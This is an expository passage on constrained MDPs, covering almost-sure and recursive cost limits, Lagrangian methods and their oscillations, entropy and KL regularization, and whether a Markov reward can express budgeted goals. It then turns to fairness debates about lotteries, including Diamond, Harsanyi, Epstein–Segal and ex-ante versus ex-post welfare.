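The agent does need to know how much it has already spent. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, adds the accumulated cost to the state and gives an infinite loss to any policy that may exceed the limit. This turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with no budget, so under standard continuity conditions some deterministic policy is optimal, as long as at least one policy can meet the limit. In the ten-round example with an almost-sure limit of 3.5, the agent chooses Fast as long as it has spent no more than 2.5, and earns a reward of 58. Tossing a coin in the fourth round would add 3 to the expected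 reward, but it would break the limit by taking the cost to 4 in half the runs.

Piunovskiy's main example is a server that can pay extra to work faster. Customers leave if they arrive while it is busy, and each lost customer carries a penalty. If total spending on faster work must stay within a limit in every run, the server should work faster whenever it has a customer and enough money left. When the spending isn't discounted, this is the only optimal policy. If the limit applies only to average spending, there are typically many optimal policies.

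The stricter limit can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose the courier has to keep her discounted tolls within 20 in every run. In runs with many breakdowns, the van spends so many days in the workshop that she can't spend the whole 20, and she can no longer make up for this by spending more in luckier runs. Her expected tolls are therefore below 20, and her expected reward is below 48. Often no policy can meet such a limit. If both roads carried a risk of breakdown, for example, no policy could guarantee at most two breakdowns.

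McMahan notes that finding a deterministic optimum is also NP-hard when limits must hold almost surely, and here randomizing no longer avoids the difficulty. If the knapsack can never hold more than 10 kg, finding the best combination of items is just as hard for an agent that may randomize.

### Limits that apply again after every history

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) proposes a limit for agents that can't fully observe the state. In its example, a rover must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A is more rewarding but has rocks with probability 1/2, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10. The rover's sensor is right four times out of five, and the expected cost may be at most 5.

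In a simplified version, the best policy chooses A whatever the sensor shows, for a reward of 12. The expected cost of A is 8 when the sensor shows rocks and 2 when it doesn't. The average is 5, so the policy is feasible, but half the time the rover chooses A despite a sensor reading that puts the expected cost above the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". A ban on randomizing wouldn't prevent it, because this policy is already deterministic.

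They require the limit to hold after every history $h$ that the policy can produce. Let $W(h)$ be the expected cost so far, given what the agent has observed, and $C_\pi(h)$ the expected cost from then on, discounted to the present step $t$. The requirement is

$$W(h) + \gamma^t\, C_\pi(h) \le B.$$

The rover can no longer choose A after seeing signs of rocks, and its best expected reward falls from 12 to 10.

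If any policy meets this requirement, some deterministic policy is optimal. To prove this, Ho and colleagues start with an optimal policy that randomizes between actions $a$ and $b$ after some history $h$. No history that begins with $h$ and $a$ also begins with $h$ and $b$, so if the agent always took $a$ after $h$, it would meet the limit after every later history in that branch, just as the original policy did. It would also meet the limit at $h$ itself, because the expected total cost at $h$ is an average of the expected totals after the next observation, which are all within the budget. The same is true of $b$, so the agent can take whichever action has the higher expected reward, and repeat this for every history after which it randomizes.

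The proof relies on counting past costs. Gan and Mandal's stricter limit also applies after every history, but only to the expected cost from then on. If that limit is 0.3, an agent making the single choice between Fast and Slow can still choose Fast with probability 0.3. The requirement of Ho and colleagues rules this out, because once the agent has taken Fast, its cost so far is 1, which exceeds the limit.

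If the agent can observe all its costs and none are negative, this requirement is the same as an almost-sure limit. The cost so far has to stay within the budget at every step, so the total cost of every run does too. The two differ when costs are hidden. If the rover's sensor shows no rocks, the requirement allows tunnel A, although one time in five the rocks are there and the cost is 10, twice the limit. An almost-sure limit would never allow A.

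Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm with several existing methods that limit cost only on average, using six test problems. On the largest version of a problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, one of these methods, CGCP, earned a reward of about 10.8, but in 36% of its runs the expected cost, given what the robot had observed, exceeded the budget at some point. The new algorithm never exceeded the budget and earned about 6.6. On a smaller version the rewards were much closer, at about 12.0 and 11.8. These differences don't measure the effect of the stricter limit alone, because both algorithms are approximate and had limited computing time. Even when Ho and colleagues raised the limit so far that it no longer mattered, the new algorithm earned much less than a standard method on some problems.

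### Dividing the action

Sometimes the agent can take part of an action. Suppose it can choose any speed $x$ from 0 (Slow) to 1 (Fast), with reward $r(x)$ and cost $c(x)$. If $r$ is concave, each equal increase in speed adds no more reward than the one before, and if $c$ is convex, it adds at least as much cost.

Let $X$ be a speed that the agent draws at random, with average $m$. Jensen's inequality gives

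$$r(m) \ge \mathbb{E}[r(X)], \qquad c(m) \le \mathbb{E}[c(X)].$$

Always driving at speed $m$ therefore earns at least as much as drawing the speed at random, and costs no more. With several budgets, the same argument applies to each convex cost separately.

Suppose a speed of $x$ has cost $x$ and the budget is 0.3. If the reward is $4 + 6x$, a speed of 0.3 earns 5.8, the same as choosing Fast with probability 0.3 and Slow otherwise. If the reward is $4 + 6\sqrt{x}$, a speed of 0.3 earns about 7.3, while choosing randomly between Fast and Slow still earns 5.8. But if the reward is $4 + 6x^2$, most of the benefit comes at high speeds. A speed of 0.3 earns only 4.54, so the agent should choose randomly between Fast and Slow even though it could choose any speed in between.

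An agent can avoid randomizing by dividing its action between the options. This requires no memory or sensor, and may earn more reward. But it only works if an intermediate action exists, and a lorry choosing between routes through two villages can't take half of each.

With more than one step, replacing a random draw with its average action may also change the future states, so concave rewards and convex costs in each step may not be enough to make randomization unnecessary. In Shen and Kübler's model, the government can set any tax rate within wide limits, yet a lottery over taxes may still raise welfare because uncertainty affects how much households save. They measure this effect by *relative prudence*, which describes how strongly uncertainty about future consumption encourages saving. With complete markets, they show that lotteries can't help if relative prudence is at most 2 and people's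 dislike of work has a suitable shape, because the whole planning problem is then concave from the second period on. When a simple bond is the only way to borrow, they prove that lotteries can raise welfare even for some standard utility functions.

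## Can a single reward function produce the randomized policy?

A designer could penalize an agent's costs instead of limiting them. Subtracting a penalty for each unit of cost from the reward turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms can solve. The penalty per unit is the *Lagrange multiplier*, written $\lambda$. But the two problems can't be fully equivalent, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy and a constrained one may not.

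### The right price leaves a tie

Suppose the agent that chooses once between Fast and Slow loses $\lambda$ in reward per unit of cost, so Fast is worth $10-\lambda$ and Slow is worth 4. If $\lambda$ is below 6, the agent chooses Fast and exceeds its cost budget of 0.3. If $\lambda$ is above 6, it chooses Slow and uses none of the budget. If $\lambda$ is exactly 6, both actions are worth 4, so choosing Fast with probability 0.3 is optimal, but so is every other mixture, including always choosing Fast. An algorithm that looks for any optimal policy may therefore return one that exceeds the budget or leaves some of it unused.

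The price does give the right *value*. If the agent gets a refund for the price of its budget, and chooses Fast with probability $p$, its expected total is

$$L(p,\lambda) = 4 + 6p - \lambda\,(p - 0.3).$$

For a given $\lambda$, the highest achievable total is the larger of $10 - 0.7\lambda$ (always Fast) and $4 + 0.3\lambda$ (always Slow). This maximum is lowest where the two lines cross, at $\lambda = 6$, where it equals 5.8, the best expected reward within the budget. This value of $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the best expected reward rises with the budget, so raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.31 raises the best expected reward by 0.06.

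With Medium as a third action (reward 9, cost 0.6), the right price is $25/3$. At that price, Slow and Medium are both worth 4 and Fast is worth only about 1.7, which correctly rules out Fast. But the price doesn't determine how likely Slow and Medium should each be. If the budget rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the best probability of Medium rises from 1/2 to 5/6, while the right price stays at $25/3$. The two problems have the same priced reward but different solutions, so no algorithm that receives only the priced reward can solve both.

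The courier with a ready van and a toll budget of 20 has the same difficulty. If each unit of toll reduces her reward by 0.4, a motorway trip is worth $12 - 0.4 \times 6 = 9.6$, and every policy is worth 40, whether she tosses coins, uses a calendar or always takes the same road.

No reward function that depends on the state and the action can make a randomized policy the only optimal one. If a randomized policy is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right penalty weight solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy", and points out that infinitely many other policies always tie with a randomized optimum.

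A reward that depends on the date can sometimes avoid this problem by making a different policy optimal. If the courier pays a surcharge of 3 for taking the motorway on the first morning and nothing extra later, her only optimal policy is to take the back road that morning and the motorway every morning after, which is also optimal under the toll budget. But whoever sets the surcharge must already know the solution, and the method doesn't work for an agent that makes only one decision, because there is no later date on which the reward could differ.

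### Moving the price up and down

Many algorithms keep adjusting the Lagrange multiplier instead of looking for a single value. They raise it when the current policy exceeds the budget, lower it when the policy leaves some of the budget unused, and improve the policy for the new multiplier.

Suppose the agent always switches to the best action at the current price, and the price then changes by the action's cost minus the budget. It rises by 0.7 after Fast and falls by 0.3 after Slow. Starting from 6.15, the first ten rounds are:

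| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 6.15 | 5.85 | 6.55 | 6.25 | 5.95 | 6.65 | 6.35 | 6.05 | 5.75 | 6.45 |
| Action | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow |

The price then returns to 6.15 and the cycle repeats. No single round's policy is optimal, but the agent chooses Fast in three of the ten rounds, so a mixture policy that picks one of the ten at random and copies its action is exactly optimal.

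The average policy works because the total change in the price is the sum of the overruns, with unused budget counted as negative. If the price stays within a fixed range, so does that sum, and the average overrun shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. With small steps, the price also stays near 6, where Fast and Slow are almost equally good, so the average policy earns close to the best possible reward.

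*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move equally often, every strategy has an expected payoff of zero, but an opponent who can adapt will exploit any strategy that doesn't play the three moves with equal probability. Similarly, every policy is equally good when the Lagrange multiplier is 6, but the multiplier stays at 6 only if the policy's expected cost is exactly 0.3.

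Changing the policy gradually doesn't necessarily stop the swings. In his post, Szepesvári simulates an agent that must take the less rewarding of two actions at least half the time. When the policy changed quickly and the Lagrange multiplier slowly, the probability of that action kept swinging between 0 and 1. With the speeds reversed, it settled at one half after slow oscillations. Szepesvári was surprised that nearly all the papers that used two speeds had changed the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, which failed in his simulation. He hadn't seen a complete proof that the reverse works.

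In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) applied the same averaging to a much wider class of goals, those that minimize a convex function of the occupancy measure. Besides CMDPs, this class includes imitating an expert's behaviour and exploring as evenly as possible. They prove that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. For example, an agent may need a randomized policy to spread its time as evenly as possible, but every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy.

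"Reward is enough for convex MDPs" treats the problem as a game between two algorithms, one that sets the rewards and one that learns a policy for them. If an exploring agent has taken the left door more often than the right one, the next reward is higher for the right door. If both algorithms learn well enough, the average of the policies approaches the optimum, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. Reward is therefore enough, as the title claims, only if the reward function can keep changing between rounds.

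The average is awkward to use because, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, it requires storing every policy from training and then drawing one. The drawn policy may exceed the budget by a lot, since the guarantee covers only the average over the draw. In a small problem, one could instead average the occupancy measures and compute a single stationary policy from the result, but tracking occupancy measures is usually impractical in a large problem. In practice, people tend to use the final policy, which may be at one extreme of an oscillation.

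### Removing the tie

Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose final policy is good. The usual approach is to add a small bonus for randomness to the reward. A common choice is the *entropy* of the agent's choice, which is zero for a definite action and highest when all actions are equally likely. For Fast and Slow, the agent then maximizes

$$4 + 6p - \lambda p + \tau\,\big[-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

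where $\tau > 0$ sets the size of the bonus. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{(6-\lambda)/\tau}.$$

Each penalty now has exactly one best policy. With $\tau = 1$, a penalty of 6 gives $p = 0.5$, and a penalty of about 6.85 gives the required $p = 0.3$.

The tie disappears because the bonus is *strictly concave*, meaning that the average of two different policies has a higher bonus than the average of their bonuses. If two policies were tied for best, the policy halfway between them would have the average of their priced rewards and more than the average of their bonuses, so it would beat both. The same argument works over many steps if we average the occupancy measures instead of the policies.

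With a small bonus, the probability of Fast is very sensitive to the penalty. When $\tau = 0.1$, the correct penalty is about 6.08, and setting it 0.1 too low raises the probability of Fast from 0.3 to 0.54. When $\tau = 1$, the same error raises it only to 0.32. But a large bonus rewards randomness that is unnecessary in the original problem. If Medium is available and $\tau = 1$, the best policy under the bonus with an expected cost of 0.3 chooses Fast about 4% of the time and earns about 6.41 instead of 6.5.

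Lu and colleagues use an entropy bonus to prove guarantees for the final policy. Their algorithm updates the policy once for each change in the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint), and pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero at each step. An earlier approach solves the problem with the bonus almost exactly before each change in the multiplier. If the starting policy is good enough, their bound on the number of updates needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 11. In a test with two actions, their policies converged to the best reward within the constraint, while those from a standard method that updates the multiplier and the policy in turn kept oscillating.

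For comparison, they cite a 2024 result by Müller and colleagues for problems with a fixed number of steps. Its bound grows like $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving the error increases it about a thousandfold. Several other earlier results assume that a run can start in any state, so they don't apply to the courier whose van is always ready on the first morning. All these rates are upper bounds, so they don't determine which algorithm is fastest in practice.

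Developers who tune language models with reinforcement learning commonly use a related term. They penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. If the original model chose Fast with probability $p_0$, strictly between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ now sets the size of the penalty, the tuned model's best odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{(6-\lambda)/\tau}.$$

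The penalty is strictly convex, so subtracting it removes the tie, just as an entropy bonus does. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, a Lagrange multiplier of about 4.65 gives $p = 0.3$. If the original model never chose Fast, the tuned model would never choose it either, whatever the multiplier.

In both cases the extra term depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, not only on the state and the action it takes. An agent with such a term therefore no longer maximizes the expected total of a fixed reward function.

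### The independence axiom

Adding a bonus for randomness gives up a property that all expected values have. In the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, this property is the *independence axiom*. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. For any lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$ and any probability $q$ strictly between 0 and 1,

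$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad qA + (1-q)C \;\succsim\; qB + (1-q)C,$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as".

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the independence axiom with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One coin gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the coin with the apple, whatever the odds of heads.

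The axiom implies that a mixture is never strictly better than all of its components. Suppose $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and let $C$ be $A$. Mixing $A$ with $A$ gives $A$, so $A$ is at least as good as $qB + (1-q)A$. Expected reward satisfies the axiom because the expected reward of a mixture is the average of its components' expected rewards.

Preferences under a budget violate the independence axiom. An agent with a budget of 0.3 prefers Slow to Fast, because Fast is over budget. If we mix both options with Slow, giving Slow a weight of 0.7, Slow is unchanged and Fast becomes a lottery with a 0.3 chance of Fast. The agent prefers this lottery to Slow, so its preference has reversed, and the mixture is strictly better than both of its components.

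Bowling and colleagues show the same reversal in a two-step example. They also argue that a CMDP can violate *continuity*, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. (Their printed example for continuity mistakenly treats one course of events as infeasible, although their own figures put it within the limit.) Fast and Slow are enough to show the violation. The agent prefers the 0.3 mixture to Slow, and Slow to Fast. Continuity then requires some lottery between the 0.3 mixture and Fast to be exactly as good as Slow. But any chance of replacing the mixture with Fast exceeds the budget, which makes the lottery worse than Slow. With no such chance, the lottery is just the mixture, which is better than Slow.

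A violation of independence may not be a mistake. The economist Peter Diamond challenged the axiom with a case about lotteries between people.

### Which goals a reward function can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which conditions a goal must satisfy for this to be true. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions.

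Independence, continuity and two simpler axioms (the agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences don't go in circles) guarantee a utility for each history. The reward for a step can then be the amount it adds to the utility, but that amount may depend on everything that happened before. A *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires a fifth axiom. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor becomes the discount. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

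In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues show that some goals can't be expressed by any Markov reward, even when only deterministic policies are considered. In one example, an agent passes through two states with the same two actions available in each, and must take a different action in each state, in either order. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so it also makes repeating the same action optimal, which the goal forbids.

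"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also reports tests on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting tested had some sets that no Markov reward could express. A linear program can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists, and find one if it does.

Bowling and colleagues trace the two-action example to the fifth axiom, and report that adding information to the state solves the problem. If the agent remembers its first action, a reward function can favor the other action next. Memory doesn't help an agent that chooses only once between Fast and Slow, because its budget violates independence. Even if the reward depends on the entire history, a mixture's expected reward can't be higher than that of its best component.

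Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that combine several rewards, and they allow randomized policies. They require a single reward to rank *all* policies correctly. If it only had to make a given deterministic stationary policy optimal, they note, the problem would be trivial. A reward of 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and 0 for any other would be enough. But learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find.

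They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. A ranking with a budget meets this condition only in special cases, such as when every policy is within the budget. For Fast and Slow, the best policy has $p = 0.3$. Policies get worse as $p$ falls to 0, and every policy with $p$ above 0.3 is worse still. A single reward can't reproduce this ranking because it can only rank policies by increasing $p$, by decreasing $p$, or as all equal. The theorem also rules out most rankings by the lowest of several expected rewards.

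### Is the budget only a stand-in for a price?

Someone who accepts the reward hypothesis can reply that these results are more about budgets than about goals. Few people believe that an expected cost of 0.3 is perfectly acceptable and 0.301 is worse than never choosing Fast. A designer may have picked the budget for convenience instead of working out how bad each unit of cost is. If a unit of cost does as much harm as 8 units of reward do good, the agent should always choose Slow. If it does as much harm as 5, the agent should always choose Fast. Randomizing is as good as always choosing one action only if the number is exactly 6, and then every probability of choosing Fast is equally good.

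The reply also covers many limits that are strict. Suppose 1,000 vans share a permit for 300 units of cost. A dispatcher who values the total reward and must not exceed the permit can assign Fast to exactly 300 vans. The dispatcher's goal concerns the whole fleet, so it can satisfy independence, and no one has to randomize. Each van could instead choose Fast with probability 0.3 as a substitute for coordination, but the total would then exceed 300 almost half the time.

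But choosing the right penalty weight in advance may be harder than setting a budget. With a budget of 0.3, the right weight is 6 if the agent has only Fast and Slow, and $25/3$ if it also has Medium. A designer who doesn't know which actions will be available can still set the budget. This is a good practical reason to use constraints, although it doesn't show that the designer's underlying goal violates independence.

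A stronger objection to the reply is that the unstated trade-off may depend on the average cost. Suppose the harm is 10 times the square of the *expected* cost. The agent then maximizes $4 + 6p - 10p^2$, and the only optimal policy is $p = 0.3$, even without a budget. If the harm is instead 10 times the square of the *actual* cost in each run, Fast is worth 0 and Slow is worth 4, so the agent should always choose Slow. Both penalties are smooth, and they are equal for any policy that always takes the same action. They differ only in whether the harm depends on the probabilities of the outcomes or on the outcome that occurs.

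So the reply succeeds if all the harm occurs in individual runs, as with fuel used or parts broken, because the expected harm is then an ordinary expected reward. It is less convincing for the lorry that must drive through one of two villages. If the only harm is noise and danger in the village it passes through, and this would be the same in either village, then both routes and the coin toss are equally bad. Anyone who strictly prefers the coin toss must care about how the risk is divided between the villages before the lorry sets out.

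## When is a lottery itself the fair outcome?

In 1967 Peter Diamond described a government that has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. Suppose the good is a kidney and the people are two patients, Ann and Bob. Getting the kidney is worth 1 to either of them, and going without is worth 0. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, sets out the expected benefits like this:

| | Give it to Ann | Give it to Bob | Toss a fair coin |
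|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's expected benefit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bob's expected benefit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A planner who wants the largest total benefit has no reason to toss a coin between two patients. Many people think she should toss it anyway, because it gives both patients a chance.

In Euripides' *Iphigenia in Aulis*, which Segal quotes, Clytemnestra tells Agamemnon that the Greeks should have drawn lots to decide whose daughter would die. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, use a legal case from the philosopher John Broome. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that lots should have decided who had to go, because a draw treats people with equal rights equally and guards against partiality. Diamond claims that a coin toss is better than simply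 naming Ann even when everybody knows the planner is impartial, so guarding against partiality can't be the only reason for the toss.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Diamond was objecting to a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. He also assumes the *Pareto principle*: if nobody prefers lottery $q$ to lottery $p$, and at least one person prefers $p$, then society prefers $p$. It follows that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities,

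$$W(p) = a_1\,\mathbb{E}_p[u_1] + \dots + a_n\,\mathbb{E}_p[u_n],$$

with positive weights $a_i$.

The reason is similar to the one that made expected reward linear in the occupancy measure. By the Pareto principle, society is indifferent between two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities, so its ranking can depend only on those utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each person's expected utility, and it averages society's expected utility in the same way. Society's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant.

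If Ann and Bob have equal weight, giving the kidney to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. A coin toss is a mixture of these two options, so the independence axiom implies that it is no better than either. Anyone who strictly prefers the toss therefore has to reject the axiom for social preferences, or say that Bob going without a kidney after losing a toss is a different outcome from Bob going without one because it was given directly to Ann.

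Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a planner should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Mongin and Pivato report in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Amartya Sen answered that this assumes an answer to the question of what those standards are, and that examples like Diamond's are a way of finding out. Harsanyi also denied that a lottery makes anything more equal, since one patient still ends up with a kidney and the other doesn't.

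### Fair chances and fair results

Whether the coin toss makes anything more equal depends on what the planner compares. Let $u_i$ be what person $i$ actually gets, and let $W$ be a welfare function that gives some weight to equality. The planner can apply $W$ to people's expected benefits, or she can apply it to each possible result and take the expectation afterwards:

$$\text{ex ante: } W\big(\mathbb{E}[u_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[u_n]\big), \qquad \text{ex post: } \mathbb{E}\big[W(u_1,\dots,u_n)\big].$$

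Suppose $W$ is the benefit of whoever is worst off. If the planner tosses a coin for the kidney, Ann and Bob each have an expected benefit of 0.5, so the ex-ante value is 0.5. But one of them is certain to end up with 0, so the ex-post value is 0. Giving Ann the kidney outright has a value of 0 by both standards. If $W$ is instead the sum of the benefits, the ex-ante and ex-post values are always equal, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

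Both standards apply before the toss, when the planner has to choose, despite their names. Adler and Sanchirico (2006) say in *Inequality and Uncertainty* that "expected individual well-being" and "expected social welfare" would be better labels.

A third prospect makes the difference clearer. Suppose the benefit is 4 instead of 1, and both people can now get it. The planner can give 4 to Ann for sure, toss a coin to decide which of them gets 4, or toss a coin to decide whether both get 4 or neither does.

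| | Expected benefits (Ann, Bob) | Sum of expected benefits | Worst-off person, ex ante | Worst-off person, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets 4 | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them gets 4 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both get 4 or neither does | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, discusses the same three prospects with a benefit of 1, and takes the intuitive ranking to be the shared toss first, then the coin toss between Ann and Bob, then naming Ann. The expected sum is the same for all three. By the ex-ante standard, tossing a coin between Ann and Bob is better than naming Ann but only as good as the shared toss, since each person faces the same odds in both tosses. By the ex-post standard, the shared toss is better than the coin toss between them because it never leaves one person ahead of the other, but naming Ann is as good as tossing a coin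 between her and Bob.

Some welfare functions that favor equality don't give this ex-post result. For example, a planner could add the square roots of the two people's benefits, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. The expected sum is still 2 for all three prospects, because it depends only on each person's own chances and not on whether they win together. A planner who prefers the shared toss ex post needs a welfare function that depends on how people's benefits compare, such as the worst-off rule.

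The shared toss is also less attractive if the benefit is survival, because either both people live or both die, and many would rather accept one certain death than an even chance of two. Fleurbaey discusses this wish to avoid catastrophes using an argument by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. In a fourth prospect, Ann and Bob each face a separate coin toss for their lives.

| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
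|---|---|---|---|
| One certain death | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate tosses | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shared toss | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Going from the first row to the second lowers the probability of exactly one death by 1/2 and raises the probability of each other outcome by 1/4. Going from the second row to the third makes the same change. A planner who maximizes the expected value of some function of the number of deaths must therefore approve of both changes or neither. If she prefers equal, separate risks to condemning one person, she must also prefer the shared toss to one certain death.

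Fleurbaey accepts this and suspects that the wish to avoid catastrophes is often an illusion. He thinks a one-in-$n$ chance that $n$ people each gain $10 is obviously better than $10 for just one of them, and he sees no reason to judge losses differently. He makes an exception for disasters that also prevent a disproportionate number of later births.

### A welfare function for the coin

Epstein and Segal side with Diamond. They keep the Pareto principle and expected utility for individuals, but replace the independence axiom for society with two other requirements.

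- *Randomization preference.* If society is indifferent between $p$ and $q$, but one person prefers $p$ and another prefers $q$, then a fair coin toss between $p$ and $q$ is better than either.
- *Mixture symmetry.* If society is indifferent between $p$ and $q$, then a lottery with odds of 1/3 for $p$ and 2/3 for $q$ is as good as one with the odds reversed, and the same is true of any other odds. This is weaker than the independence axiom, which would make all these lotteries exactly as good as $p$ and so rule out randomization preference.

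Given continuity, they prove that society must then rank lotteries by a *quadratic* function of people's expected utilities, one containing only the utilities, their squares and products of pairs. The function must increase with each utility and be strictly quasi-concave, which means that the midpoint between two different but equally good points is better than both.

One direction of the proof is short. Write $U(p)$ for the list of expected utilities under $p$. For any quadratic $W$ and any weight $\alpha$,

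$$W\big(\alpha U(p) + (1-\alpha)U(q)\big) - W\big((1-\alpha)U(p) + \alpha U(q)\big) = (2\alpha-1)\,\big[W(U(p)) - W(U(q))\big].$$

If $p$ and $q$ are equally good, the right-hand side is zero and reversing the odds makes no difference. Under quasi-concavity, a fair coin toss between them is then better than either option.

For Ann and Bob, one family of such functions is

$$W = k\,(u_A^2 + u_B^2) + 2\,u_A u_B, \qquad 0 \le k < 1,$$

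where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are expected benefits. At $k = 1$ this would be the square of their sum, which gives the same ranking as the sum. Lower values of $k$ put more weight on equality. With $k = 1/2$, naming either patient for the kidney has a value of 0.5, a lottery with odds of three to one has a value of about 0.69, and a fair coin has 0.75. The shared toss doesn't get any extra credit, because $W$ only takes expected benefits into account.

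Mixture symmetry is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 and Bob 3, and another gives Ann 2 and Bob 1. A planner who cares only about the worst-off person is indifferent between them. If the first option has probability 1/3, both people expect 5/3, but if it has probability 2/3, Ann expects only 4/3. The planner therefore prefers the first lottery, whereas mixture symmetry requires indifference between the two. Epstein and Segal would call this preference a bias towards the people who prefer the second option, since society has already judged that the competing claims balance. The planner could reply that the claims balance only when one option is certain. If so, a preference for coin tosses is compatible with many more welfare functions than the quadratic ones.

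### When everyone prefers the gamble

A planner who judges policies by their results instead of the chances they give people may have to reject a policy that everyone prefers. Adler and Sanchirico compare two policies for a pair of people, Janet and John, who start out equally well off. One policy is a lottery that raises the well-being of one of them by 900, with equal chances for each. The other raises both by 400 for sure. If each person wants the highest expected well-being, both choose the lottery, which gives each an expected gain of 450. But the lottery is certain to leave one of them with no gain and 900 behind the other, so a planner who looks at the worst-off person in each result chooses the policy that raises both by 400.

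A milder concern for equality can have the same effect. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a planner chooses between two coin flips. The first decides who gets 81 and who gets 9, and the second decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second. But a planner who adds the square roots of the two amounts values the first at 12 and the second at 13, however the coin lands. Adler and Sanchirico prove that every welfare function that gives weight to equality leads to some conflict of this kind if the planner applies it ex post.

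The three prospects show why no planner can have everything. Suppose she accepts all of the following:

1. She is impartial, so "Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 0" is as good as the reverse.
2. If two policies have equally good results however chance turns out, the policies are equally good.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two policies beforehand, so is she.
4. It is better for both people to get 2 than for one to get 4 and the other 0.

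The first two conditions imply that tossing a coin for the 4 is as good as giving it to Ann. The third implies that the coin toss is as good as giving both people 2 for sure, because each expects 2 either way. So giving both people 2 is no better than giving Ann 4, which contradicts the fourth. Fleurbaey proves a more general version of this result. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published impossibility theorems about fairness and risk in 2012.

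All sides accept impartiality, so each gives up one of the other three requirements. Harsanyi gives up the preference for equality, at least when benefits are already in units of utility. Diamond, Epstein and Segal give up the second requirement, since they think tossing the coin is better than naming Ann even though every result is equally good. Fleurbaey, and Adler and Sanchirico, give up the third requirement.

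Some economists have tried to combine the two standards by averaging them. If the planner takes the midpoint between the ex-ante and ex-post values for the worst-off person, the three prospects score 0, 1 and 2, which is the intuitive ranking. Mongin and Pivato describe several more sophisticated versions. They also report Fleurbaey's 2010 objection that such a compromise can have the drawbacks of both standards, and the midpoint rule does. It ranks the coin toss above naming Ann, though no result is better, and it scores Janet and John's lottery at 225 and the sure gains at 400, though both of them want the lottery.

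### The name nobody can read

Fleurbaey thinks a planner can be right to overrule people who all want the same thing, because she knows something about the result that they don't. After the coin toss for the kidney, one patient will have it and the other won't. Before the toss, the eventual loser has false hopes and the eventual winner has needless fears. Someone who could see the future would ignore both and look only at the result. The planner doesn't know who will lose, but if she is impartial, the name doesn't matter to her. She can therefore reach the same judgment as an observer who knows everything, and Fleurbaey thinks she should.

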